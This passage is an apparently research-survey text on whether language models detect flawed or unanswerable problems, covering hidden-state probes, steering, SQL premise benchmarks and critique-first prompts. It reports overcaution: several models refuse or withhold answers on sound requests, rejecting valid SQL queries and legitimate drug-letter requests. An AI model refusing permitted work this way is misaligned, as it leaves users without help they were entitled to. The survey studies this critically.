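On SUM, using the probe as the trigger led to more abstentions than using an interim "I don't know", and to more correct answers on sound problems, for all five models. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about flaws that is missing from the models' interim answers. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled SUM problems, and its advantage was less consistent on UMWP.

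### Before the first word of the reply

In all of their tests, Liu and colleagues mentioned in the prompt that the problem might be unsolvable. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, left out that hint and used only "Answer concisely:" followed by a question. They recorded the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so any information there about a flaw in the question could not have come from a warning or from the model's written reasoning.

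The researchers built 800 pairs of maths questions and 800 pairs of questions about Python code. The two questions in each pair involved the same operation, but one had an answer and the other broke a formal rule. The flawed questions included dividing 84 by zero, finding cot(−540°), which is undefined, and calling a text function on a number. The researchers tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

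Their probe is a single direction, found by subtracting averages:

d = (μ_U − μ_A) / ‖μ_U − μ_A‖

Here μ_U and μ_A are the average hidden states for the impossible and answerable questions. Dividing by the length of their difference gives d a length of one. Before averaging, Du and Hu removed the 100 directions in which the answerable questions varied most, because these mainly reflect topic and wording. They scored each new question by how closely its hidden state, with the same directions removed, aligned with d.

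The mean AUROC was 0.939, and the lowest score for any model in either subject was 0.841. Question length could not explain this, because length alone scored 0.498. Difficulty explained little of it, since the same direction scored only 0.61 at separating hard answerable questions from easy ones, compared with 0.96 for impossible questions. At least for these rule violations, models carry information about the flaw even when they are not asked about it.

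Wording is harder to rule out as an explanation. Du and Hu varied the phrasing, but the alternatives they list as tested do not include a classifier that uses only the words. Wagner used that control to expose wording cues in another dataset. Some of the flaws, such as division by zero, are visible in a single symbol. The AUROC for division by zero was at least 0.97 in each of an earlier set of eight models.

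For the inverse of a singular matrix, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.96. One of these questions uses the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), which has no inverse because its determinant, 2 × 2 − 4 × 1, is 0. A model has to calculate this. Undefined trigonometric values were also harder, at 0.67 to 0.87.

A low score does not prove that the information is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes cases where a representation changed a model's output even though three decoding methods had failed to read the answer from it. Still, the pattern suggests that the signal before the reply is strongest for flaws a reader could see at a glance.

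### A routing failure

To explain why models often do not report the flaw, Du and Hu compare the direction for impossibility with one that earlier research had found to control whether models refuse harmful requests. If models used the same mechanism for impossible questions, the two directions should point the same way. The mean cosine of the angle between them was 0.087, or about 85 degrees, where a cosine of 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular.

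They therefore call the problem a "routing failure" rather than an "encoding failure". The model has represented the impossibility, but its learned refusal mechanism does not use that information. This separation was largely present before the models were trained as assistants. In six base models, the impossibility direction already had a mean AUROC of about 0.98, and its angle to the refusal direction was similarly wide.

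The comparison with safety refusals is a weak test of this account. "cot(−540°) is undefined" is a mathematical statement, and a model could point this out perfectly without using the mechanism by which it refuses to help with a crime. Du and Hu examined 50 replies to impossible questions from each of four models in each subject, and found none that used plain refusal language such as "I cannot answer".

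Du and Hu address this with a second comparison, using only the impossible questions. They compared the model's hidden states on questions where its reply acknowledged the problem with its hidden states on questions it answered anyway. The resulting direction was related to the impossibility direction from their main comparison but far from identical to it, with a mean cosine of 0.40.

Two details of this comparison make the failure look like more than a routing problem. Without any steering, the four models acknowledged the problem in 184 of 386 usable replies (about 48%), so whatever connects recognition to the reply was working in those cases. The positive cosine also means that the questions a model flagged scored higher, on average, on the impossibility direction than those it answered. Recognition therefore seems to have been weaker in the failures, as Liu and colleagues' confidence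 scores also suggest. This evidence is suggestive at best, because three of the eight individual cosines were too uncertain to exclude zero.

### Steering as a test of use

Steering goes further than probing because it tests whether changing the information changes what the model does. Du and Hu added the impossibility direction while four models answered sound questions, and subtracted it while the models answered impossible questions they would normally flag. They measured how often the behaviour reversed, then subtracted the reversal rate for a random direction of the same strength.

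In 10 of 24 tests, all in maths or code, the direction reversed behaviour 33 to 52 percentage points more often than a random direction did. Both adding and subtracting it worked on Mistral 7B in both subjects, while the effect on Qwen3-14B was strong in code but not in maths. The tests with passages from SQuAD 2.0 showed weaker effects or had too few usable cases. At high strengths, many replies became gibberish, which the researchers counted as failures. AI systems helped to label the replies, and the first author reviewed only the uncertain cases.

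These results make it unlikely that the direction is just a by-product. But adding it makes models flag sound questions, and subtracting it makes them miss flaws they had flagged. A more direct test of a routing failure is to add the direction when a model is about to answer an impossible question. Du and Hu tried this in a coarser experiment with 16 models, choosing the best strength each time. Invented answers to impossible questions fell by an average of 13 percentage points in maths, 9 in code and less than 1 for the passages. If the only fault were that a clear signal failed to reach the reply, strengthening it might be expected to help more.

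Other experiments show that a signal can be readable inside a model without being useful for steering it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, but steering along the probe's direction made models fabricate more. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that the correctness of a model's reasoning can be read from its hidden states, but steering along the corresponding directions brought no consistent improvement.

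### Separate signals for knowing and saying

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, 2026) tested a wider range of flaws. They used 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions of them, made by removing information or adding a contradiction. They trained two probes on each of seven models. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable.

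One problem asks how many licence plates have two different letters and two different digits, if the two letters must be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170. The verbalization probe predicted that the model would treat the problem as solvable, while the knowledge probe classified it as unsolvable. The first view predicts this pattern, but the knowledge probe was not very reliable on that model, with an AUROC of 0.66. On the best of the seven models, its AUROC was 0.87. Both scores are lower than those for Du and Hu's rule violations.

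Xiros and colleagues then looked at how the probes responded to a warning in the prompt that the problem was very likely unsolvable. For 55.2% of the unsolvable problems given to Gemma 4 31B, the warning changed the verdict of the verbalization probe but not that of the knowledge probe. The reverse happened for 8.4%. The pattern was similar in the other models, and the researchers conclude that warnings mainly change what models say about a problem.

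This result is weaker evidence than it appears against the idea that recognition begins when someone asks, because the design partly guarantees it. The correct label for the knowledge probe is the same whatever the prompt says, and the researchers trained the probe on all the prompts together, so it learned to ignore differences between them. The label for the verbalization probe changes whenever a warning changes the reply. Slobodkin and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate probes with and without the hint, so their evidence that the information is present without a hint is more convincing, although it comes from older models and reading comprehension tasks.

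The study also casts doubt on the idea that the rising accuracy Liu and colleagues found reflects a signal that strengthens during the trace. On the same model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the knowledge probe did better than chance from the earliest part of the trace and then stayed roughly level. Liu and colleagues averaged their predictions over more and more tokens as the trace continued. Averaging reduces noise, so accuracy could rise even if the signal at each token stayed the same.

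The effect of steering again differed between models. In Qwen3-4B, steering increased abstention on unsolvable problems, but at high strengths it also raised abstention on solvable ones from about 1% to between 60% and 80%. Xiros and colleagues largely prevented the increase on solvable problems by steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated a flaw. In Gemma and Llama, steering moved the hidden states as intended but had no detectable effect on abstention. The direction that the knowledge probe reads may therefore have little influence on whether these two models abstain.

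### Flaws that only a calculation reveals

A signal for one type of flaw does not always work for another. Lavi and colleagues' directions had F1 scores of about 82 to 84 on the kind of passage question they were derived from. They scored only 59 to 62 on the false presuppositions in CREPE, even with a threshold adjusted for that dataset. Du and Hu's maths direction, tested on the false-premise questions in FalseQA with an earlier set of models, had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.90.

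The same model can also report one flaw and overlook a closely related one. One problem in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) requires a total in dollars but gives no prices. When the researchers added that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it could not determine the total. When they instead added that Jones sold each item for $3, a price they had made up, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. Accepting a price from the user may be reasonable, so the example is better evidence that models check for missing data than that they ignore false data.

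None of these hidden-state experiments tested physical inconsistencies that only a calculation reveals, such as the gauge reading on Yang and Wang's beam. The closest comparison is the singular matrices, for which the signal before the reply was weak in several models.

Whether a model recognises flaws like these during solving probably depends on whether the solution requires the calculation that reveals them. The F1 question, for example, does not require it, so asking about flaws could prompt a calculation that the model would otherwise have skipped. The model would then recognise the flaw only once asked, contrary to the first view. But asking would also make the model better at telling flawed problems from sound ones, which the second view does not predict.

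## Do warnings improve judgement or only add objections?

A warning might lead a model to check something it would otherwise have skipped, or it might only make the model more likely to object. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 recent models, using flawed and sound versions of the same requests and two warnings of different strength.

### Paired database requests

The task is to translate an English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model receives the question and the database's schema, which describes its tables and columns. One sound question is how many tweets have been posted on Wednesday. The schema includes a column for the day of the week, so the query only has to count the matching rows. The flawed version is how many tweets are likely to be posted next Wednesday, a forecast that standard SQL cannot make from the stored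 data.

The benchmark has 1,800 pairs of sound and flawed requests, 200 for each of nine types of flaw. The sound versions come from Spider and BIRD, two widely used collections of database questions. For eight of the types, GPT-5.1 rewrote the question to add a flaw, and then another model and human reviewers filtered the results. For the ninth, the researchers kept the question and removed a part of the schema needed to answer it. Two of the types, ambiguity and unclear intent, allow several answers rather than none, so 400 of the flawed requests are not ill-posed in the narrow sense.

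Each model received every request with three prompts:

- **No warning.** The prompt asked for a query and a reason, and the model could leave the query empty.
- **Mild warning.** The prompt added that the question "may contain errors" and that the model must assess its validity before answering.
- **Assertion.** The prompt stated that the question "is logically flawed and contains incorrect premises" and told the model to explain the problem.

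With the mild warning and the assertion, the model also had to mark the request as valid or invalid. The assertion is false for every sound request, so a model has to contradict its instructions to mark a sound request as valid. The hint in FaultyScience and the warning in the mechanics tests were weaker than the assertion, because they left open whether the problem had a flaw.

### What the models did

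GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each reply to a flawed request recognised a flaw. For sound requests, Lin and colleagues took the verdict, and whether there was a query, directly from the reply. The table shows percentages, and the arrows run from no warning to the mild warning to the assertion. The last column has only two figures because the prompt without a warning did not ask for a verdict.

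| Model | Flaws detected | Sound requests given a query | Sound requests judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 31.9 → 67.2 → 93.1 | 98.8 → 90.3 → 52.3 | 82.6 → 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27.2 → 70.6 → 92.3 | 100 → 99.5 → 94.1 | 99.0 → 70.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2 → 67.3 → 85.3 | 98.4 → 96.9 → 78.8 | 87.0 → 57.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2 → 89.8 → 97.8 | 93.8 → 45.5 → 14.9 | 43.7 → 3.4 |
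| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5 → 72.3 → 96.8 | 99.2 → 73.7 → 0.4 | 66.5 → 0.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's results are the strongest evidence that a mild warning can improve judgement. Its detection rate more than doubled, and it still judged 99% of the sound requests valid, so the warning did not simply make it object to everything.

DeepSeek V3.2 detected far more flaws than Gemini under the same warning, but it also called 56% of the sound requests invalid. Llama 3.1 8B contested a similar share of sound questions (57%) in Wagner's test on CREPE, so the tendency to object to sound requests is not confined to small models.

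Under the assertion, Qwen3.5-397B handled nearly all the flawed requests correctly but wrote a query for only 0.4% of the sound ones. For example, it refused to count Wednesday's tweets because it could not confirm from the schema whether the database stored the day as a full name or an abbreviation.

Claude Opus 5.5 detected the most flaws without a warning, so it had less to gain from one. Among the 16 models, only Gemini judged more sound requests valid when told they were flawed. Spotting flaws in one kind of problem evidently does not guarantee spotting them in another. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had both rejected all 70 impossible designs in one of the mechanics tests, but without a warning here, Opus 5.5 missed half of the flaws and GPT-6.1-Sol missed 58%.

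### Discrimination and threshold

The measures d′ (how well a model tells flawed from sound requests) and c (how much suspicion it needs before it objects) can separate the two effects of a warning. Lin and colleagues do not report either, so the values below are calculations from their published rates, not results from the paper. A hit is a detected flaw, and a false alarm is a sound request that the model calls invalid. For the average under the mild warning, the hit rate is 0.672 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.826 = 0.174:

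d′ = z(0.672) − z(0.174) ≈ 0.45 + 0.94 ≈ 1.38

| Model | d′, mild warning | d′, assertion | c, mild warning | c, assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 1.38 | 1.02 | 0.25 | −0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.87 | 1.96 | 0.89 | −0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.34 | −0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.11 | 0.19 | −0.71 | −1.92 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.02 | −0.72 | −0.08 | −2.21 |

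The assertion greatly lowered the threshold in every row, and it appears to have made discrimination worse. Part of this apparent decline in discrimination comes from the scoring, because a hit required the judges to agree that the reply recognised a flaw, while a false alarm required only the verdict "invalid". This explains Qwen's d′ of −0.72, which would otherwise mean that Qwen objected more readily to sound requests than to flawed ones. If Qwen called nearly everything invalid, as seems likely, its true d′ under the assertion was close to zero.

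The paper also gives enough data to score hits and false alarms in the same way, at least for all the models together. Under the mild warning, the models returned 25,119 verdicts of "invalid", of which 20,100 were on flawed requests. Under the assertion, they returned 47,250, of which 27,701 were on flawed requests. Each prompt drew about 28,800 replies to each kind of request, so the hit rate was about 70% under the mild warning and 96% under the assertion, and the false-alarm rate was about 17% and 68% respectively.

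With these rates, d′ is about 1.46 under the mild warning and 1.31 under the assertion, while c falls from 0.21 to −1.12. On this fairer comparison, the assertion barely changed how well the models told flawed requests from sound ones, and nearly all of its effect was on their threshold for objecting. The figures are approximate because they pool models with very different thresholds. The values of c are useful only for comparing prompts on the same requests because, as Dong and colleagues point out, a threshold estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on a benchmark's mix of examples.

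### Comparing a warning with no warning

The experiment is less informative about the larger question of whether the mild warning improved on no warning. The prompt without a warning had no verdict field, so it has no matching false-alarm rate. The 98.8% in the table shows that models almost always wrote a query for a sound request, but some may also have criticised the request in their stated reason. The mild warning was also added together with the verdict field, which may have had its own effect, since in the mechanics tests a field for reporting flaws by itself worked much like a warning.

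The only measure common to all three prompts is whether the model withheld a query. Lin and colleagues scored this for flawed requests, giving half credit when a model partly held back. The models' average score was 17.7% with no warning, 63.5% with the mild warning and 93.6% with the assertion. Under the same three prompts, they wrote no query for 1.2%, 9.7% and 47.7% of sound requests.

Treating these as hits and false alarms gives a d′ (discrimination) of about 1.33, 1.64 and 1.58, while c (the threshold for withholding a query) falls from 1.59 to 0.48 and then to −0.73. Even without a warning, the models withheld queries far more often for flawed requests than for sound ones, so they could already distinguish the two to some extent, as the first view holds. But their threshold for withholding a query was high. The warnings mainly lowered that threshold, as the second view holds, and improved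 discrimination slightly at most.

This comparison is rough. The assertion prompt left out the instruction to generate SQL, which made an empty query a more natural response. When the false-alarm rate is as low as 1.2%, d′ also depends heavily on the assumption that the models' suspicion follows bell curves of equal width. The rise in d′ from 1.33 to 1.64 is too small to show that the mild warning improved the models' judgement.

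### Which flaws a mild warning reveals

Averages also hide large differences between types of flaw. The table shows the percentage of each type that the models detected under the mild warning.

| Type of flaw | Detected |
|---|---|
| Question contradicts itself | 97.2 |
| Question conflicts with the schema | 92.3 |
| Request is beyond what SQL can do | 90.0 |
| Request needs outside knowledge | 86.1 |
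| Concept has no counterpart in the data | 75.7 |
| Question omits a necessary condition | 61.1 |
| Schema lacks a necessary part | 58.6 |
| Question is ambiguous | 24.2 |
| Intent is unclear | 19.3 |

One self-contradictory question asks which episode both won and lost the same award in 2017. An ambiguous one asks "What are all the titles?", although the database has both song and album titles. Llama 4 Maverick listed the song titles without mentioning the albums.

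The models objected to about 22% of the ambiguous and unclear requests, compared with 17% of the sound ones. This corresponds to a d′ of less than 0.2, so they hardly distinguished vague requests from sound ones. The d′ was about 2.6 for the two kinds of contradiction and about 1.8 for the seven types other than ambiguity and unclear intent. These values use the false-alarm rate for all sound requests, because Lin and colleagues do not report a separate rate for each type.

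A mild warning therefore works well when something in the request openly conflicts with something else, but it helps much less when the flaw is something the request fails to specify. This may also partly explain why the results differ from those of the mechanics tests, where each flaw contradicts a definite physical limit or measurement.

### Objecting for the wrong reason

The judges also checked whether each reply identified the right type of flaw. Correct identification rose from 31.1% with no warning to 61.9% with the mild warning and 79.0% with the assertion. Replacing the mild warning with the assertion raised detection by 26 percentage points but correct identification by only 17.

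Those 17 points are evidence that telling a model a request is flawed does more than make it agree, because the model still has to identify the flaw. But a lower threshold for reporting flaws could have the same effect without any improvement in judgement, because the model would report weak suspicions it would otherwise have dropped, and some would be right.

The kinds of failure that remained also changed. Lin and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,000 replies that missed the flaw, named the wrong type or still included a query. In 81% of the failures without a warning, the model made an unsupported assumption. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked how many serious allergies a patient had. The database did not record severity, so the model counted the allergies whose descriptions contained "serious" or "severe".

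Under the assertion, unsupported assumptions fell to 31% of failures, while misuse of the available evidence rose from 1.5% to 58%. When it misused evidence, the model treated a few example rows as the whole database, or denied that the schema contained something that was there. The same mistake can cause a false alarm even without a warning. Opus 5.5 refused to write a query to find when Rome ("Roma") hosted the Olympics because the city did not appear in the rows it had seen. A correct query would have worked whether or not the full database contained Rome.

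These percentages are shares of the failures. Failures became much rarer under the assertion, and only 980 of the 8,000 replies came from that prompt. The invented assumptions resemble the silent repairs of the third view, but the replies give little sign that the models noticed a flaw before filling the gap. Before sampling, the researchers had also removed the replies that correctly identified the flaw and answered anyway, which are the clearest cases of a model recognising a flaw without rejecting the problem.

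### Is it wrong to agree with the prompt?

Some of the false alarms under the assertion may be reasonable, because the person writing the prompt may know things about the data that the schema does not show. A model that fully trusted the assertion would call every request flawed, and its d′ would be zero even if it could have told the requests apart by examining them. A low score under the assertion can therefore reflect trust in the prompt as well as poor judgement.

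However, the models could check the prompt's statement against the schema. When told that the question about Wednesday's tweets was flawed, DeepSeek V3.2 replied that the table had a column for the day of the week and wrote the query. It contradicted the prompt in this way for only 3.4% of the sound requests. Gemini did so for 70.4%, which shows that a model can reject a false statement. The prompt also told the models to examine the question's assumptions, so a model that accepted the statement without checking it did not fully follow the instructions.

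Some models agreed with the prompt but did the task anyway. Under the assertion, Llama 4 Maverick judged only 36.3% of the sound requests valid, yet it wrote a query for 97.4% of them. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro said the number of Wednesday tweets could not be calculated, then gave the correct query for calculating it. A program that relied on the verdict would discard that correct query.

The warnings did not worsen the queries that models wrote for sound requests. On the 1,726 sound requests whose answers Lin and colleagues could check reliably, 72% of the queries written were correct with no warning, 72% with the mild warning and 76% with the assertion. But the share of requests that received a correct query fell from 71% with no warning to 65% with the mild warning and 40% with the assertion, mainly because the models withheld more queries.

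### Are the sound requests really sound?

Some of the apparent false alarms may be fair objections. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had experts audit 498 examples from BIRD, one of the two sources of sound requests, and found errors in 52.8% of the examples. Many errors were in the reference query, which would not make the question flawed, but 78 questions were ambiguous. One asks for a doctor's diagnosis when two tables contain a diagnosis.

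BIRD supplied 807 of the 1,800 pairs. If the same share of those questions were ambiguous, about 7% of the supposedly sound requests would be flawed. Even if the models had objected to every one, those objections would account for only about seven percentage points of the false-alarm rate, which was 17% under the mild warning and 68% under the assertion. The contribution is probably smaller, because Lin and colleagues mostly used a filtered version of BIRD and the models rarely noticed ambiguity.

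### When few requests are flawed

Half of the requests in PremiseSQL are flawed, so even a model that objects too readily is often right to object. Flawed requests are probably much less common in ordinary use. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 requests (5%) are flawed and models behave as they did in the benchmark. The table shows how many of their objections would be correct.

| Model and prompt | Flawed requests objected to | Sound requests objected to | Share of objections that are correct |
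|---|---|---|---|
| Average, mild warning | 34 | 165 | 17% |
| Average, assertion | 47 | 645 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, mild warning | 35 | 10 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, assertion | 46 | 281 | 14% |

For the average model, only about one objection in six would be correct under the mild warning, and one in 15 under the assertion. In the benchmark, where half of the requests are flawed, 80% of "invalid" verdicts were correct under the mild warning and 59% under the assertion. Under the mild warning, Gemini would detect about as many flaws as the average model but raise only a small fraction as many false alarms.

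The real proportion of flawed requests depends on who is asking and what they are asking about. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) examined 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with language models, and judged that about 13% rested on a false presupposition. At that rate, 37% of the average model's objections would be correct under the mild warning and 17% under the assertion. But false presuppositions are only one kind of flaw, and database users may make different mistakes.

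Wang and colleagues also compared plain answering with methods that make models look for false presuppositions. Across four benchmarks, the methods that did better on flawed questions generally did worse on sound ones. When the researchers weighted the results by the 13% rate, plain answering performed best.

They traced much of the problem to weak fact-checking. Without any sources, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false presuppositions in questions about cancer, but it accepted only 33% of the true ones, compared with 74% when the facts were simpler. Database requests are easier to check because the schema contains much of the evidence a model needs. This may be why a mild warning did so little harm to Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance.

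The weighted score counts a needless correction and a missed false premise as equally bad, which is not always appropriate. A needless objection may only require the user to send one more message, while an undetected flaw could put a wrong number into a financial report. In the 5% example, with the mild warning, the average model would detect about 18 more of the 50 flaws but withhold about 81 more queries for sound requests. That is between four and five withheld queries for each extra flaw detected, so the warning is worth using only if missing a flaw is about five times as bad as withholding a needed query. Gemini would detect about 22 more flaws and withhold about five more queries, so the warning would be worth using even if the two errors were equally bad.

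## Permission to decline, critique-first prompts and their costs

A warning tells a model that a problem may be flawed. Other prompts allow the model to decline, require it to assess the problem before solving it, or ask for an answer under every consistent reading of the data. Researchers have shown large gains on flawed problems with most of these prompts, but in several cases they never tried the prompt on sound problems.

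### Permission to decline

Training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model may treat even a nonsensical request as something it has to carry out. Permission to decline should help if that is the obstacle.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested this with requests about medicines. They chose 50 drugs with one brand name and one generic name each. Tylenol and acetaminophen, for example, are two names for the same painkiller. They asked five models to write a persuasive letter saying that the drug under one name had new side effects and that people should take the other instead. The same group had earlier found that all five models could match such names almost perfectly, so ignorance cannot explain why they wrote the letters.

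The permission prompt told the models they could reject the request and encouraged them to consider whether it contained a logical flaw. Another prompt reminded them to first recall how the brand and generic names correspond. The table shows how many of the 50 requests each model rejected.

| Model | Ordinary request | With permission | With permission and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 32 | 47 |
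| GPT-4o | 0 | 31 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | Some improvement | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | Little change | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | Little change | At least 33 |

Permission had a large effect on GPT-4, but GPT-4 still wrote 18 of the 50 letters, so reluctance to refuse was probably not the only obstacle. Adding the reminder led to 15 more rejections, perhaps because GPT-4 had not connected the two names until prompted. The effect of the reminder alone is less clear, because Chen and colleagues list Llama 3 8B among the models it helped most but later describe its effect on that model as limited.

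A reminder like this works only if someone already knows which fact exposes the flaw. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes such reminders impractical for the wide range of flawed requests users might send.

For Llama 3 8B, the combined prompt mostly produced refusals without the right explanation. These rose from 1 to 33, and they are poor evidence that the model had recognised that the two drugs were the same.

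Permission alone has had less effect in other tests. Sonnet 5 rejected few of the flawed mechanics problems although it could answer with the status "cannot solve", and most of the reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable problems although they were allowed to say "I don't know". The permission prompt for the drug letters also mentioned a logical flaw, so it was partly an instruction to check for one, much as the "flawed" status field was in the mechanics tests. This may partly explain the difference.

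### Legitimate requests

Chen and colleagues did not test the permission and reminder prompts on legitimate requests, so nobody knows how many useful letters those prompts would have prevented. A suitable control would have been a request to recommend an alternative to a drug with a real safety problem.

They did test legitimate requests on two models that they had trained to reject illogical ones. The training data paired 300 illogical drug requests with replies that larger models had written under the combined prompt. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's rejections rose from 12 to 100 and Llama 3 8B's from 30 to 99. But the trained GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 legitimate requests, some of them based on real drug recalls, and the trained Llama 3 8B complied with 12.

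Chen and colleagues do not consider this over-rejection, because the models always explained that the request might be unrealistic, but refusing a sound request is still a false alarm. Twenty requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a rate between a quarter and two-fifths is high. The trained models kept almost all of their performance on general benchmarks, which suggests that such benchmarks can miss this kind of harm.

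### Dual-critique prompting

A *critique-first prompt* makes the model write an assessment of the problem before solving it. Each word a language model writes depends on what it has already written, so an objection in the assessment can influence the answer.

An early study, *Enhancing Large Language Models Against Inductive Instructions with Dual-critique Prompting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), put each of 150 false claims, mostly common misconceptions, into seven prompts. One prompt asked whether the claim was true, three asked questions that assumed it was true, and three asked for a piece of writing based on it.

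The method is "dual" because the model criticises both the user's instruction and its own reply. In the one-step form, a single prompt tells the model to "identify any errors or harmful information in the following instruction", reject and correct whatever it finds, and give a truthful and safe response. In the two-step form, the first prompt asks only for the errors. The model's analysis stays in the conversation, and a second prompt asks for a response based on it.

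For the claims with a single false premise, the table shows the percentage of ChatGPT's replies that contained no false or harmful content. GPT-4 graded the replies using evidence about each claim.

| Type of prompt | Ordinary | One-step critique | Two-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the claim is true | 92.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Asks a question that assumes the claim | 59.5 | 93.3 | 85.8 |
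| Asks for writing based on the claim | 22.5 | 90.0 | 71.7 |

ChatGPT could evidently recognise most of the false claims, because it usually identified them as false when asked. With the one-step critique, it identified them almost as often in its other replies.

The two-step version did worse on the harder prompts, although it used more computation. Wang and colleagues found that if the model's analysis in the first step was mistaken, it had trouble recovering in the second. With another model, ChatGLM2, the one-step critique raised the score on writing tasks from 25.2% to 55.8%, while the two-step version scored 24.2%.

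Every claim in the test was false, even in the prompts that asked whether a claim was true, so the test cannot measure how often the models would object to true claims. The closest thing to a control was MT-Bench, which scores general conversation and problem-solving out of 10. The one-step critique lowered ChatGPT's score from 8.51 to 8.24 and that of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, from 7.59 to 7.04. Wang and colleagues call these drops minor. Because each score is an average over mixed tasks, it is unclear whether the drops came from unnecessary objections or from slightly worse answers throughout.

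### A critique-first prompt with sound controls

*Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 150 school word problems with a flawed version, made for example by adding contradictory conditions or removing necessary information. Its prompt, "Critical Calculation and Conclusion", asks the model to check whether the problem is reasonable before calculating, and to stop and explain what is wrong if it meets an error during the calculation.

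The comparison prompt asked the model to reason step by step, without mentioning flaws. The paper reports the share of flawed problems that each model identified and an F1 score for flawed and sound problems together. With equal numbers of each, these two figures are enough to work out the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = 2 × hit rate / F1 − 1 − hit rate

For GPT-3.5 with the critique-first prompt, this is 2 × 0.88 / 0.75 − 1 − 0.88, or about 0.47. The table uses the same calculation for all five models. The arrows show the change from the step-by-step prompt to the critique-first prompt, and the first two columns are percentages.

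| Model | Flawed problems identified | Sound problems called flawed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75 → 95 | 5 → 11 | 2.3 → 2.9 |
| Qwen-Max | 71 → 94 | 3 → 11 | 2.4 → 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33 → 88 | 2 → 47 | 1.6 → 1.3 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 23 → 39 | 3 → 7 | 1.1 → 1.2 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 11 → 34 | 4 → 25 | 0.5 → 0.3 |

Ma and colleagues interpret the F1 scores as evidence that the prompt does not make models find fault indiscriminately. This is reasonable for GPT-4 and Qwen-Max, but with the prompt GPT-3.5 called nearly half of the sound problems flawed. Its F1 score still rose from 48.5 to 75.0, because it had previously missed so many flaws that the additional ones it caught outweighed the false alarms. A prompt can therefore raise F1 and still be unusable on ordinary problems.

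The threshold for objecting fell in all five models. The two strongest may also have become better at telling flawed problems from sound ones (measured by d′), as expected if writing a critique leads a capable model to check something it would otherwise have skipped. But with 150 problems of each kind, any of the changes in d′ could be due to chance.

The scoring may also have inflated both rates. It searched replies for expressions such as "unreasonable", which a model is more likely to use when it has to discuss whether a problem is reasonable. A reply saying there was nothing unreasonable about a sound problem might have counted as an objection.

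Requiring an assessment need not reduce performance much when the model is good at assessing. The mild warning in PremiseSQL also required an assessment before the query, and the best model's performance hardly dropped.

### Solving "with criticism"

In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran a later and much larger version of the word-problem test with a lighter prompt. The prompt added the sentence "Please solve these problems with criticism" but did not require a separate assessment. The benchmark pairs 1,129 flawed problems, from school arithmetic to competition mathematics, with their originals. In one flawed problem, Zaid spends two-thirds of a $6,000 salary on rent, donates three-quarters of the rest and gives $700 to his daughter, which leaves him with −$200.

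DeepSeek-V3 graded the replies to flawed problems. A reply got full marks if it identified the main flaw, explained it and proposed a valid correction, and half marks if it was partly right or vague. On the sound problems, the researchers measured how often the final answer was correct.

They also trained two models on replies that identified flaws through short, step-by-step reasoning, then tested them on unseen problems. These models had a different test set, so their starting scores differ too. The last column shows how common flawed problems would have to be for the gain to equal the loss, if one mark on a flawed problem counts the same as one correct answer to a sound problem.

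| Model and method | Score on flawed problems (%) | Sound problems solved (%) | Break-even share of flawed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt | 43.6 → 66.9 | 88.4 → 87.0 | 6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompt | 63.1 → 69.5 | 92.0 → 89.9 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, training | 41.1 → 49.0 | 80.3 → 79.9 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, training | 34.9 → 46.3 | 70.9 → 67.6 | 23% |

Ma and colleagues argue that the losses are acceptable because nobody can assume that real problems are correct. Whether the losses are acceptable depends on how often real problems are flawed. The prompt raises Qwen2.5-7B's score on flawed problems by 23 points and lowers its accuracy on sound ones by 1.4 points, so if 5% of problems were flawed, its overall score would fall slightly. The reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had less to gain because it already found many flaws without the prompt, and it also lost more.

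The break-even shares are rough, because a difference of one or two points could be partly chance and an undetected flaw can do more harm than an error on a sound problem. The accuracy figures also miss some false alarms, since a model that needlessly criticised a sound problem but then gave the right answer would still be scored as correct.

### Checking the premises of programming tasks

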